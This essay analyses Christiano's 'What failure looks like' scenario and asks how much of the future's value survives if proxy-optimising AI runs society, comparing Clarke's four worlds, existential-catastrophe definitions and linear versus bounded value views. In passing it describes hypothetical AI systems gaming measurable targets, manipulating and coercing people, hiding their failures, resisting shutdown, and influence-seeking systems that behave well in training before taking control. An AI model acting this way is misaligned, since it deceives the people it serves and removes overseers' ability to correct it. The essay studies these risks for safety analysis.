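# How much value would be lost if AI systems pursuing measurable proxies ran much of society?

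## The scenario and the question it leaves open

People often cannot measure what they want, so they try to improve a proxy, which is something close to it that they can measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar examples, such as test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Each number has some connection with the goal behind it but leaves part of that goal out.

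The value lost to an imperfect proxy depends on how hard anyone pursues it. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the problem as overoptimisation, or using a metric so heavily that further effort either achieves nothing or does harm. Society keeps its earlier gains if further effort achieves nothing, but harmful effort can erase them and leave society worse off than when it started.

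In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, applied this old worry to a whole society run largely by AI systems. In Part I of the post, AI systems get very good at delivering what people can measure, people hand more and more of society over to them, and human intentions gradually lose their influence over where the world is going. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He thought failure would probably not look like the stock picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else.

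The scenario assumes that researchers have failed to solve intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what the people it works for want it to do. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, and a system without intent alignment can be very competent at the wrong task. When Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, suggested that groups of humans might settle the universe with the help of their AIs and each build a utopia that was in fact terrible, Christiano classed that as a different problem. In Part I, people lose the ability to choose their future rather than choosing a bad one.

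### How human intentions lose their hold

Christiano starts with a voter, Bob, and a candidate, Alice. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and see which work, or build a model of his behaviour and search it for the action that gets the vote. Both methods work for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time, but they are not much use for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. No quick result shows whether that help was good, so the helper has to understand the situation and why one action would turn out better than another.

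*What failure looks like* contains five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading me | Helping me find out what is true |
| Making me feel less uncertain | Adding to my knowledge of the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction I report | Helping me to live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crimes |
| Making me richer on paper | Giving me more real control over resources |

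Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can try an enormous number of strategies and search huge spaces of possible actions, both of which require a score. Tobias Baumann, commenting on the post, asked why advanced AI should make this worse, given that human organisations also chase measurable targets and a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely means a few technologies that either try many things and do more of what works, or consider many things and do the one that a model predicts will work. He agreed that AI need not have this bias, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. The scenario therefore rests on a claim about how people train AI systems, and that claim would no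 longer hold if a training method handled hard-to-measure goals equally well.

People now have a powerful influence on the future by thinking and talking about what they want it to be. Christiano expects this kind of reasoning to weaken relative to reasoning honed by trial and error. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted this in the comments. He argued that as AI systems grow more capable, people can also use them to improve human reasoning, and for that reason he somewhat expected Part I to be solved by default. This is a real gap in Christiano's argument, because he assumes that AI strengthens the pursuit of measurable goals faster than it strengthens people's understanding. He gives a reason to expect such a difference but doesn't estimate how large it would be.

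Suppose it is large. People will still want to use the new power, so they build proxies for what they care about and set AI systems to work on them. Companies use profit to measure what they do for consumers, and in the end much of that profit comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who own shares in these companies try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Legislatures pass laws that seem to address real problems, but later that appearance is achieved by damaging the public's ability to perceive problems at all. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, a longer post about the same scenario, Sam Clarke (2020) states an assumption that Christiano had left implicit, that AI is by then responsible for a very large fraction of the economy.

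For a while, people cope by improving proxies that go wrong and adding rules against the worst manipulation and abuse. This works as long as somebody can see what has gone wrong. As the system becomes more complicated, correcting it becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people turn to trial and error for that too. Correction then needs its own measurable objective, perhaps a longer-term one, which raises the original problem again. Christiano writes that large attempts at repair eventually meet opposition from the combined effort of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

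He does not expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses that they have, and there may be populist movements for reform, mostly misdirected. A state that substantially slows AI down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion is divided, with some reason, since people are getting richer and the forces that take control away from them look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. People can argue in good faith about whether these AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The systems also optimise for the appearance of prosperity, which makes the problem harder to recognise.

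### One police department, from start to finish

Law enforcement is the easiest of Christiano's examples to follow. Residents want less crime, but a city cannot count the crimes that nobody reports. It can count complaints and ask people how safe they feel, so it directs its AI systems to reduce complaints and raise reported feelings of safety. At first, decent police work is probably among the best ways to do both, since fewer burglaries lead to fewer complaints about burglary.

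Donald Hobson, in a comment under Christiano's post, imagined a system that takes a shortcut by making the crime report form longer, so that fewer people finish it and reported crime falls. Officials would quickly notice and stop it. Hobson found this reassuring because he thought such a system would have to go through many tricks, and many corrections, before it found one that humans missed. He did not expect the mismatch of goals to be much worse than it is under modern capitalism.

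Christiano expects the process to continue past that point. Each round of correction removes the tricks that officials spot, so the remaining ones get harder to find. The officials then need AI systems to do the checking, and somebody has to choose a score for those systems. By the end, both of the department's numbers look excellent, but it is creating a false sense of security, hiding information about its own failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating residents.

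How far this goes depends in part on how general the systems are and how far ahead they plan. Clarke considers an AI police service that must minimise complaints by the end of each day. It would gain nothing from a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless, because the benefit would arrive too late to count. It might still give better protection to people who file no complaints. A more general system with a longer horizon could do far more harm, and would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since the reported sense of security would probably fall without it.

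Part II of Christiano's post describes AI systems that seek influence and do well in training because good scores help them get it. They behave usefully until society could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. Then they stop being useful, and humans lose control completely, probably amid obvious destruction.

### Worse than what?

Readers of Part I could easily conclude that almost everybody ends up much worse off than they are now. The economist Robin Hanson read it that way and objected to the prediction. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* treats people and their AI systems as principals and agents, like owners and managers. Agents who know things their employer cannot see can earn extra income, which economists call "agency rents", and the employer gets less of what he wanted. Economists have studied these losses at length and typically find them modest, even though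 their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly. Hanson thinks it plausible that the losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so that doing twice as much loses about twice as much and still leaves people ahead. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse on average by choosing smarter ones.

Christiano answered that the child monarch does worse when the neighbouring king gets much cleverer advisers, because the child then has to defer more and more to his own advisers to keep up. He also denied that his scenario needs unusually large agency rents. He said that AI probably makes people richer in absolute terms but shrinks their share of influence over the future, which they care about as well as their wealth.

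I think Hanson and Christiano disagree because Hanson compares the scenario with the present, while Christiano compares it with a future that people could have steered themselves. One can accept all of economists' findings about agents and employers and still think that most of the future's value is at stake, because the models measure what the agent takes while doing the job, but not what it later does with the wealth.

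Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained that posts like Christiano's lead readers to imagine a future without robot armies. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of Part II, but he did not think they were a short-term concern in Part I. He thought even fairly crude training should produce systems that avoid killing people, for instance training them to take actions likely to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. When things have gone wrong in Part I, the videos still look fine, and seeing the deep problem would require engaging with facts too complicated for humans to understand.

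In the same exchange, Christiano took back some of his wording. Part I ends with a sentence about humanity spreading through the stars while its present values are only one force among many, and not a particularly strong one. He said the description was misleading about how long this stage would last, and called that sentence the worst offender. He expected the loss of control to get worse quickly and a robot takeover to follow, perhaps on the order of a year later. This complicates the question of what the half-steered future would be worth, since Christiano, who wrote its best-known description, warned that it might be brief.

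### The size of what is at stake

Christiano refers to the stars because the stake he has in mind is the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. This is far more than would be at stake if humanity's future were confined to Earth, where "one force among many" would describe a political arrangement that one could compare with others. LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his post, has an entry on the cosmic endowment that describes it in terms of the stars that probes from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries those stars out of range.

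That expansion makes the endowment finite. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within reach the affectable universe and puts its contents at about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars. About 95 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe lie outside it for good. The boundary is the greatest distance that something leaving today at the speed of light could ever cover, which *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives as

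$$R_{max} = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{a(t)}\,dt \approx 16.6 \text{ billion light years.}$$

Here t₀ is the present, a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size today, and the speed of light is 1. As a(t) grows, each further year of travel adds less to the total, which levels off. Real spacecraft would not get as far as light. One that travels forever at a constant fraction of the speed of light covers that fraction of the distance light would. At half the speed of light, spacecraft could reach half as far in every direction, which is an eighth of the volume, or roughly 2.5 billion galaxies if they are spread evenly.

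Ordinary judgements about winning and losing are hard to apply at this scale. One per cent of 20 billion galaxies is 200 million, and everything humans have ever done has taken place in one galaxy.

### Clarke's question

Clarke took up the scenario in September 2020, after about 70 hours of work, most of it on a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He pointed out that Part I does not have AI systems directly causing human extinction. For it to count as an existential catastrophe in its own right, some inferior state of the world must lock in, meaning that people can no longer correct it even if they come to want to. That left two things unclear: how likely the lock-in is, and how bad the locked-in world would be. Most of Clarke's post concerns the likelihood, for which he describes five mechanisms that run from short-term incentives to active resistance by the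 AI systems. He had only what he called rough thoughts on the severity, and they include four possible worlds:

- Humans become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly go extinct, much as some insects do today. Clarke rates this as much worse than the current world.
- Disease and ageing are gone, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in virtual realities that are addictive and unrewarding. This too is worse than the current world.
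- Humans keep some influence over the future, their values are one force among many, and they can make use of only 1% of the cosmic endowment. Clarke rates this as better than the current world.
- People lead fairly worthwhile lives with the help of AI systems that pursue proxies. They corrected the proxies along the way, and the proxies ended up capturing much of what people value. This is much better than the current world, although humanity still does not use the whole endowment.

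Clarke thought that Christiano had something like the 1% world in mind, but could not see why it would be the most likely of the four. He called this an important open question and suggested making progress on it by studying systems that already optimise for what is easy to measure, such as CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime, and the pressure on academics to publish.

He was right that the original post does not settle it. Investors who wrongly believe that they are changing the world, and residents with a false sense of security, would fit well in the comfortable world without understanding. Christiano's remarks about wealth and fractions of influence point to the 1% world. Other readers have gone further in both directions. Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, argued that almost any easily measured goal, if a system optimises it hard enough, ends in a universe full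 of "molecular smiley faces", and that humans would not keep even a tiny fraction of it. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Christiano's post, was more hopeful. He suggested that human values might be a complex combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world, in which case proxies with the right structure could represent what people care about, but he added that he did not know. These comments were written quickly and offer little evidence, but they show how much informed readers could disagree about what the same few paragraphs implied.

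Part of the difficulty is that Clarke's four worlds differ in several ways at once. He ranks them against the present, and by that standard the 1% world is a success. Compared with everything humanity could have reached, it may be a 99% loss, but that depends on what AI systems do with the rest of the endowment, which Clarke does not say. In the best of his worlds, they run society in ways that capture much of what people value, so it matters much less who is formally in charge.

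The question can be split into three parts. The first is how large the human-steered share is, meaning the fraction of resources whose use human intentions determine, and whether that share lasts. Shulman suspected that it would not stay at an intermediate level. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to fix the remaining problems, and if they have lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly everything.

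Another question is how much the human-steered share is worth. If value rises in proportion to resources, 1% of the endowment, used as well as possible, yields 1% of the value that the whole could, but if a few galaxies are enough for most of what matters, 1% might be worth nearly as much as the whole. Moral philosophers disagree about this, and experiments on AI systems won't resolve it.

The rest is the proxy-run share, the fraction of resources controlled by AI systems optimising proxies. It could be worth nothing, like a galaxy full of machinery that serves no one, or it could hold a good part of what people wanted, or it could be actively bad. Eli Tyre, another commenter on Christiano's post, observed that in this scenario it really matters how much the AI systems suffer or enjoy their existence.

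A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this last part. Let the best future that humanity could feasibly reach have the value 1 and extinction the value 0, and suppose that value is proportional to resources. If humans steer a fraction h and use it perfectly, and each unit of the remainder is worth b times as much as a unit in the best future, the total is

$$V = h + (1-h)\,b.$$

With h at 1%, a worthless proxy-run share (b = 0) gives a total of 0.01. If the proxies capture half of what matters (b = 0.5), the total is about 0.5. If they produce something mildly bad (b = −0.1), the total is about −0.09, which is worse than extinction on this scale, even though people in the human-steered part may live splendid lives. The formula is crude because it assumes that neither share affects the other and relies on a contestable view about resources and value. But as long as the human-steered share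 is small and value keeps pace with resources, the answer to Clarke's question depends almost entirely on b, which is the quantity Christiano and Clarke said the least about.

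## What separates a flawed future from a bad one

Clarke ranked his four worlds against the present, as most people would. Comparing a future with extinction shows whether it is worth having at all, and comparing it with the best future humanity could feasibly have reached shows how much it has missed. In the table below, only the comparison with the present is Clarke's. The other two follow from his descriptions.

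| Clarke's world | Compared with today | Compared with extinction | Compared with the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans slowly die out | Much worse | Ends in the same place | Loses almost everything |
| Comfort without freedom or understanding | Worse | Better, if the lives are still worth living | Loses almost everything |
| Some human influence, and use of 1% of the cosmic endowment | Better | Better, unless the other 99% contains a lot of suffering | Loses about 99%, if value keeps pace with resources and the rest is worthless |
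| Good lives with the help of corrected proxies | Much better | Better | Could lose a little or a lot |

The three comparisons give the same result for the world in which humans die out, but different results for the 1% world. The 1% world is better than today and the world of comfort without freedom is worse. Yet they look almost the same next to the best feasible future, because the 1% world is worth about 0.01 of it and the other probably less. Comparing worlds with the best feasible future therefore obscures differences that would matter enormously to anyone living in them.

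A future could be better than today's world for decades and much worse after that, so the comparison depends on the date chosen. In *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, Clarke posted a very short summary of Christiano's scenario. A reader replied that the scale of the disaster becomes apparent only some time after the story stops, when AI systems are taking the Solar System apart and humanity survives only if something deliberately maintains it. Clarke edited his summary to make the scale clearer.

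The answer also depends on what one thinks of the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that many moral views imply we are living through a moral catastrophe now. A cosmopolitan can point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers can point to the number of people who follow the wrong faith or none. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress animal farming, which gives tens of billions of animals a year miserable lives. They think this suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so that the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. If they are right, "better than today" is a low standard, and a future could improve every human life but still be worse overall if animals suffered more.

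How bad human extinction would be depends on who or what is left, so it is a less firm point of comparison than it looks. Greaves (2023), surveying definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that another kind of being could replace humans without this being a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors were intelligent and could feel. She allows that the same might be true of AI systems that feel nothing, if they went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. So the part of society run by AI systems pursuing proxies could have value even if it served no human purpose, but nothing about profit or reported crime as a target makes that likely.

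### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, put these comparisons on one scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future. They define extinction as humans dying out with no morally valuable successor. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only about one outcome in ten thousand would be better.

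A gamble fixes the numbers in between. Take some future F and compare having it for certain with a lottery that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The expected value of the lottery is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p,$$

so the value of F is whatever p makes the two equally good. If an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction is better than F for certain, F is worth less than 0.5.

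They call a future mostly great if it is worth at least 0.5, and near-best, or a "eutopia", if it is worth at least 0.9. They add that there is "nothing magical" about the 0.5 line. Going from 0.10 to 0.20 gains as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55, although only the second crosses the line.

Anyone who gives the 1% world a value of 0.01 has to accept that a gamble with a 2% chance of the best feasible future and a 98% chance of extinction is better than 200 million galaxies of flourishing for certain. Many people will find this absurd, and they should give the 1% world a higher score. The score reflects a moral judgement about how much additional flourishing is worth, on which linear and bounded views disagree. It also concerns only which prospect is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that even a moral view that ranks every outcome need not always recommend bringing about the best one,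 so someone can think the gamble is better and still think it wrong to take it.

The scale can assign a single number to each future only for moral views that can compare any two prospects and rank them consistently, in the sense of standard expected utility theory. It cannot assign a number to either a free but poor world or a rich but supervised one for a person who thinks the two cannot be compared.

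The scale continues below zero, which is the value of extinction. If a future has a value of −0.1, a lottery with a 1 in 11 chance of the best feasible future and a 10 in 11 chance of this one is exactly as good as extinction. Futures valued at 0.001 and −0.1 both fall far short of the best feasible future, but the first is better than extinction and the second is worse.

A future can also score barely above zero without being bleak. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many futures well short of the best would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". The score compares a future with everything that might have been, most of which is on too large a scale for anyone to miss. People in a future worth 0.00001 could be healthier, freer and happier than anybody alive today, even if other galaxies stood empty.

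### When a loss counts as an existential catastrophe

Researchers who study these risks call the worst losses existential catastrophes. Christiano's Part I does not end in extinction, so whether it counts as one depends on how much permanent loss the definition requires.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), applying it to any outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes a category that fits Clarke's question closely, the "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation reaches roughly the highest level of technology it could ever have but permanently achieves only a small part of the value this made possible. A permanent 1% world is a clear case if 1% of the resources yields only a small part of the value. Bostrom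 leaves readers to judge how small that part must be.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but says in a passage quoted in a Convergence Analysis post that most of the potential must be gone and very little must remain. The 1% world meets both conditions if its value is near 0.01. A permanent future worth 0.4 meets only the first, because a good deal of the potential remains.

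Ord also counts a future as an existential catastrophe if it merely locks in the present when humanity could have done far better. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, because the child may not suffer at the time but loses a great deal in the long run. He even includes a "desired dystopia", which is popular with the people in it, such as a world that never recognises some serious form of injustice. The Convergence Analysis post concludes that Christiano's scenario would probably qualify under Ord's definition. The post favours reserving the term for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential and putting smaller permanent losses in a separate class, but warns that these could also matter a great deal.

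The term "potential" causes trouble when some hope remains. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future still possible is as good as it was before the takeover, so if potential means the best that can still happen, no potential has been lost, which can't be right. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had already dealt with a similar case by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. By this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe because it removes most of the expected value. If the last chance of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost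 too.

Greaves argues that "potential", properly understood, comes to the same thing as expected value. Her own preferred definition requires a permanent loss, and she measures the loss against what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately and painlessly. Leaving aside her more careful treatment of probability, an event counts if

$$E_{before} - E_{after} > \alpha\,(E_{before} - E_{extinction}),$$

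where E is expected value and α is the "large fraction". She suggests that α might be 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and she doesn't mind the vagueness because the idea itself is vague. With extinction at 0, the condition becomes E(after) < (1 − α) × E(before). If the 1% world is worth 0.01, its arrival is an existential catastrophe at the 90% threshold only if humanity's prospects were previously worth more than 0.1. At the 50% threshold, they need only have been worth more than 0.02.

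Suppose humanity had one chance in a thousand of reaching the best feasible future and would otherwise go extinct. If that future is worth 1, humanity's prospects would be worth 0.001, and settling permanently into the 1% world would make them ten times better. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event an "existential eucatastrophe" if there is much more expected value after it than before. They point out that Bostrom's definition instead compares us with the most optimistic future we could reach. The same 1% world can therefore be a disaster by Bostrom's definition and a eucatastrophe by theirs, even if everyone agrees about what happens in it.

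All these definitions work best for a takeover or some other identifiable event, and Part I doesn't describe one. Suppose society made a hundred separate decisions to hand some function over to AI systems, and each permanently removed 4.5% of the remaining expected value. No single decision would come near a 50% loss, but together they would leave about 1% of the original value. Applying the definition to the whole process makes more sense, as the Convergence Analysis post does when it allows for slow catastrophes that nobody recognises as catastrophes.

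People may also learn of the loss long after it has happened. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else reasonably keeps hoping. She would date the catastrophe to the takeover, because anyone who discovers the truth later is only learning of a loss that has already occurred. The residents of Christiano's well-policed city could likewise see encouraging figures for years after their last chance to change course.

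People don't agree on how much loss is too much. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant treated losing 10% of the future's value as an existential catastrophe, and another replied that some people who care most about the long run would regard getting 90% as basically a win. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, a future that keeps 90% is near-best. The two sides might agree on every fact and give the future the same score, so it would be odd for much to depend on which word they use for it.

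### Four tests

It is more useful to ask separately about each thing that can go wrong. These comparisons and definitions yield four tests, and evidence about AI systems or human institutions can bear on one without settling the others.

**Are people's lives good by their own informed judgement?** The inhabitants of Clarke's world of addictive virtual realities might still report high satisfaction, so the judgement has to be informed. The test is what people would say if they understood how their world worked, knew what else had been possible, and had not been manipulated. Even this test can fail, because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, future people could shape their own preferences, and their children's, to be content with circumstances that are mediocre next to what they might have had. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life good. If only pleasant experience counts, a person's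 informed judgement is merely evidence about her wellbeing. On a view that also values knowledge and friendship, a blissful life without either is a poor one.

**Can people still correct errors?** Most of the definitions involve permanence, which depends on whether people have a realistic chance of correcting errors. The chance must be realistic because a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would otherwise count as correctable. The ability to correct errors also affects how much a future is worth. Suppose a world will be worth 0.01 if nothing changes, but there is a 30% chance that people regain control and reach a future worth 0.8. Its expected value is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.25, roughly 25 times what it would be without that chance.

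**Is there suffering on a large scale?** People's judgements of their own lives leave out animals and might leave out digital beings. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that digital beings could vastly outnumber biological ones and that their owners might treat them like any other software. Suffering also needs its own test because moral views disagree about how much happiness elsewhere can make up for it. Greaves notes that views which give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply that extinction would be bad. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's definition of existential risk for treating mass suffering short of extinction as a lesser category. His definition does cover more than extinction, but the criticism holds for suffering that ends. Greaves gives an extreme example in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of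 people and tortures them, then dies, and the world returns to normal. A definition that requires permanent loss leaves this case out.

**How much of the attainable value does the future reach?** The 0-to-1 scale is meant for this question. This test counts losses that no one alive would notice, such as galaxies that could have held good lives but are empty.

A future can pass some of these tests and fail others because the tests concern different beings and different times. The present passes the test of correction, at least in part, but the suffering of farmed animals alone is enough for it to fail the test of suffering. The future that Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion happy people and very little suffering, could pass every test except that of attainable value, because on some moral views it would achieve almost none of the value that was possible.

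A future can also have high total value and still fail in other ways. If value adds up in proportion to resources, a future might contain 0.7 of good and 0.1 of suffering and come out at 0.6, which is mostly great. But that 0.1 is enough suffering to cancel the good in 2 billion galaxies used as well as possible. A future full of flourishing AI systems might also reach a high total while the remaining humans lived badly. And a near-best future that nobody could alter would fail the test of correction, but it would lose little value if the people who fixed it in place had been right about what was good.

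The permanent 1% world fails the correction test by definition. Clarke says too little about it to tell whether it would pass the other three.

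## What a small share of the cosmos is worth

Suppose that Clarke's 1% world lasts. People permanently decide what happens in one hundredth of the cosmic endowment, and AI systems pursuing proxies decide what happens in the rest. (Whether people could hold on to even that much is a separate problem.) The formula in the first section assumed that people use their share perfectly. Dropping that assumption adds one term:

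$$V = h\,u + (1-h)\,b.$$

The new term, u, is the value per unit of the human-steered share, h, and b is still the value per unit of the proxy-run share. A unit that someone uses as well as possible counts as 1. The equation is this report's own and isn't based on a published model. It holds only on a linear view, where twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that only linear views let us divide the universe into large parcels, value each one separately, and add up the results.

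With h at 1%, the totals are:

| Value per unit of the proxy-run share | People use their share perfectly (u = 1) | People use it a fifth as well (u = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 0.299 |
| −0.1 | −0.089 | −0.097 |

How well people use their own share makes little difference in the last two rows. If the proxy-run share is worthless, doubling the human-steered share from 1% to 2% adds 0.01, and raising b from 0 to 0.01 instead adds almost as much. A b of about −0.01 cancels the value of a 1% human-steered share, even if people use it perfectly. For the 1% world to be mostly great, b would have to be at least 0.495, meaning the AI systems would have to use their share about half as well as anyone could.

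On a linear view, a society that made perfect use of the Milky Way alone would score one 20-billionth.

If the proxy-run share of a 1% world is worthless, even 0.01 may be far too high a value for that world. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources probably produce much more value per unit than nearly all other uses. As part of their evidence, they cite extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described moments of happiness during his epilepsy that seemed worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that the two writers were probably exaggerating, and a survey of remembered intensity is weak evidence about what minds of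 another design might feel. Their better argument is that a reasonable chance that a few uses are vastly better than the rest has much the same effect, because that possibility dominates the average.

Suppose ordinary happy lives achieve a thousandth of what the best use of the same resources would. People who fill their 1% with such lives then score 0.00001. The first section's conclusion that nearly everything depends on b holds only if the size of b, whether positive or negative, is more than about a hundredth of u. If the proxy-run share were full of ordinary happy minds, b would be 0.001 and the share would add about 0.001 to the total. People who used their own 1% as well as possible would add ten times as much. On this kind of linear view, it matters a great deal whether the people who still have a say look for the best use of their share.

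### Views with a ceiling

Many people will already be reluctant to give up 200 million flourishing galaxies for a 2% chance of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the problem starker with a much smaller future, their common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people. These people live on Earth, or beyond it if they like, can do almost anything that harms nobody, and can choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

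On a linear view, value is proportional to resources, so a guaranteed society around one of the roughly 10²² stars within reach is worth no more than 10⁻²² of the best future. A gamble with one chance in 100,000 of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is worth at least 0.000009 of the best future, which makes it vastly better than the guarantee.

People who can't accept this have a reason to prefer a bounded view, on which value approaches a ceiling. A simple curve with this shape is

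$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-x/k},$$

where x is the fraction of the endowment that somebody uses well and k determines how soon the curve levels off. Setting k at 0.2% of the endowment, or 40 million galaxies, gives these values:

| Fraction used well | Linear view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (20 million galaxies) | 0.001 | 0.39 |
| 1% (200 million) | 0.01 | 0.993 |
| 10% (2 billion) | 0.1 | Above 0.999 |

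On this bounded view the 1% world is near-best, provided the other 99% does no harm.

The same curve still gives common-sense utopia a score of only about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, because one solar system is so much smaller than 40 million galaxies. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill give it 0.8 on their bounded views. To match that, the curve would need a k of about 0.6 of a solar system. They give it 0.0001 on the linear view, but this must stand in for some much smaller number, since at 0.0001 the utopia would beat the gamble.

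So a view can put a ceiling on value and still imply that everything in our galaxy is negligible. Anyone who adopts a bounded view because the gamble seems absurd needs a ceiling low enough for a single solar system to nearly reach. With a ceiling that low, people in the 1% world have about 10²⁰ times as many stars as they need to get close to it.

### Why most ceilings don't help

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views, which put a ceiling on value, are still very hard to satisfy. Much depends on what the ceiling applies to, and they think it most naturally applies to the value of the whole universe. On leading theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite. If so, it very probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, and everything humanity could ever do would add little to the total value.

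A curve that levels off looks straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose everything humanity could add is a millionth of k. Then 1% of the resources produces 0.010000 of the difference humanity could make, so the 1% world is worth about the same as on the linear view.

The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. This lets a small share get close to the ceiling, but it can also favour a policy that gives the universe a worse prospect. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. One policy adds 4 in either case, for a total of 4 or 14. Another adds 15 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 5 if the rest is worth 10, for a total of 15 or 5. The second policy gives the universe a better prospect, because its lower total is 5 rather than 4 and its higher total is 15 rather than 14, with the same chances.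 But if each further unit from humanity counts for less, the view can favour the certain gain of 4. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this violation of a principle called stochastic dominance as a major problem for such views.

A bounded view also has to combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. It can count them jointly, by subtracting the bad from the good and then applying the curve f, or separately, by applying the curve to each and then subtracting. If G is the amount of good, B is the amount of bad, and the view treats the two symmetrically, joint counting gives f(G − B) and separate counting gives f(G) − f(B).

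Moorhouse and MacAskill compare 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and no bad. If k is 1 unit, joint counting gives the first outcome 0.9999 and the second 0.993, so the first is slightly better. Separate counting lowers the first to 0.37 and leaves the second at 0.993. The extra 5 units of good add less than 0.01 because the curve has already levelled off, but the unit of bad subtracts 0.63.

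Separate counting seems more natural to Moorhouse and MacAskill, and it makes tiny amounts of bad decisive. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains their essay, MacAskill (2025) writes that a future can fail to be mostly great if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes towards bad things. The argument assumes a ceiling low enough that a good society around one star gets at least halfway to it. By symmetry, one star system's worth of bad then lowers the score by at least 0.5, so a civilisation could fill every other star system within reach with good lives and still score no more than 0.5. MacAskill compares this share of resources with the same share of the world's wealth of about $400 trillion. His footnote puts that sum at under a ten-millionth of a cent, but dividing $400 trillion by 10²² gives about four millionths of a cent, which is still negligible.

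The table below applies both methods to the 1% world, with k at 0.2% of the endowment and people using their own share perfectly.

| What the proxy-run share contains, per unit | Linear | Bounded, joint | Bounded, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 of good | 0.307 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 of good and 0.1 of bad | 0.307 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 of bad | −0.089 | −1.00 | −0.01 |

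The second and third rows have the same b, so they have equal value on a linear view, and joint counting gives both the maximum. Separate counting gives the third row a value of zero, because the good and the bad have both reached their limits and cancel out. If we count separately, we need to know how much suffering there is as well as the average value of the proxy-run share, even if the good outweighs the suffering.

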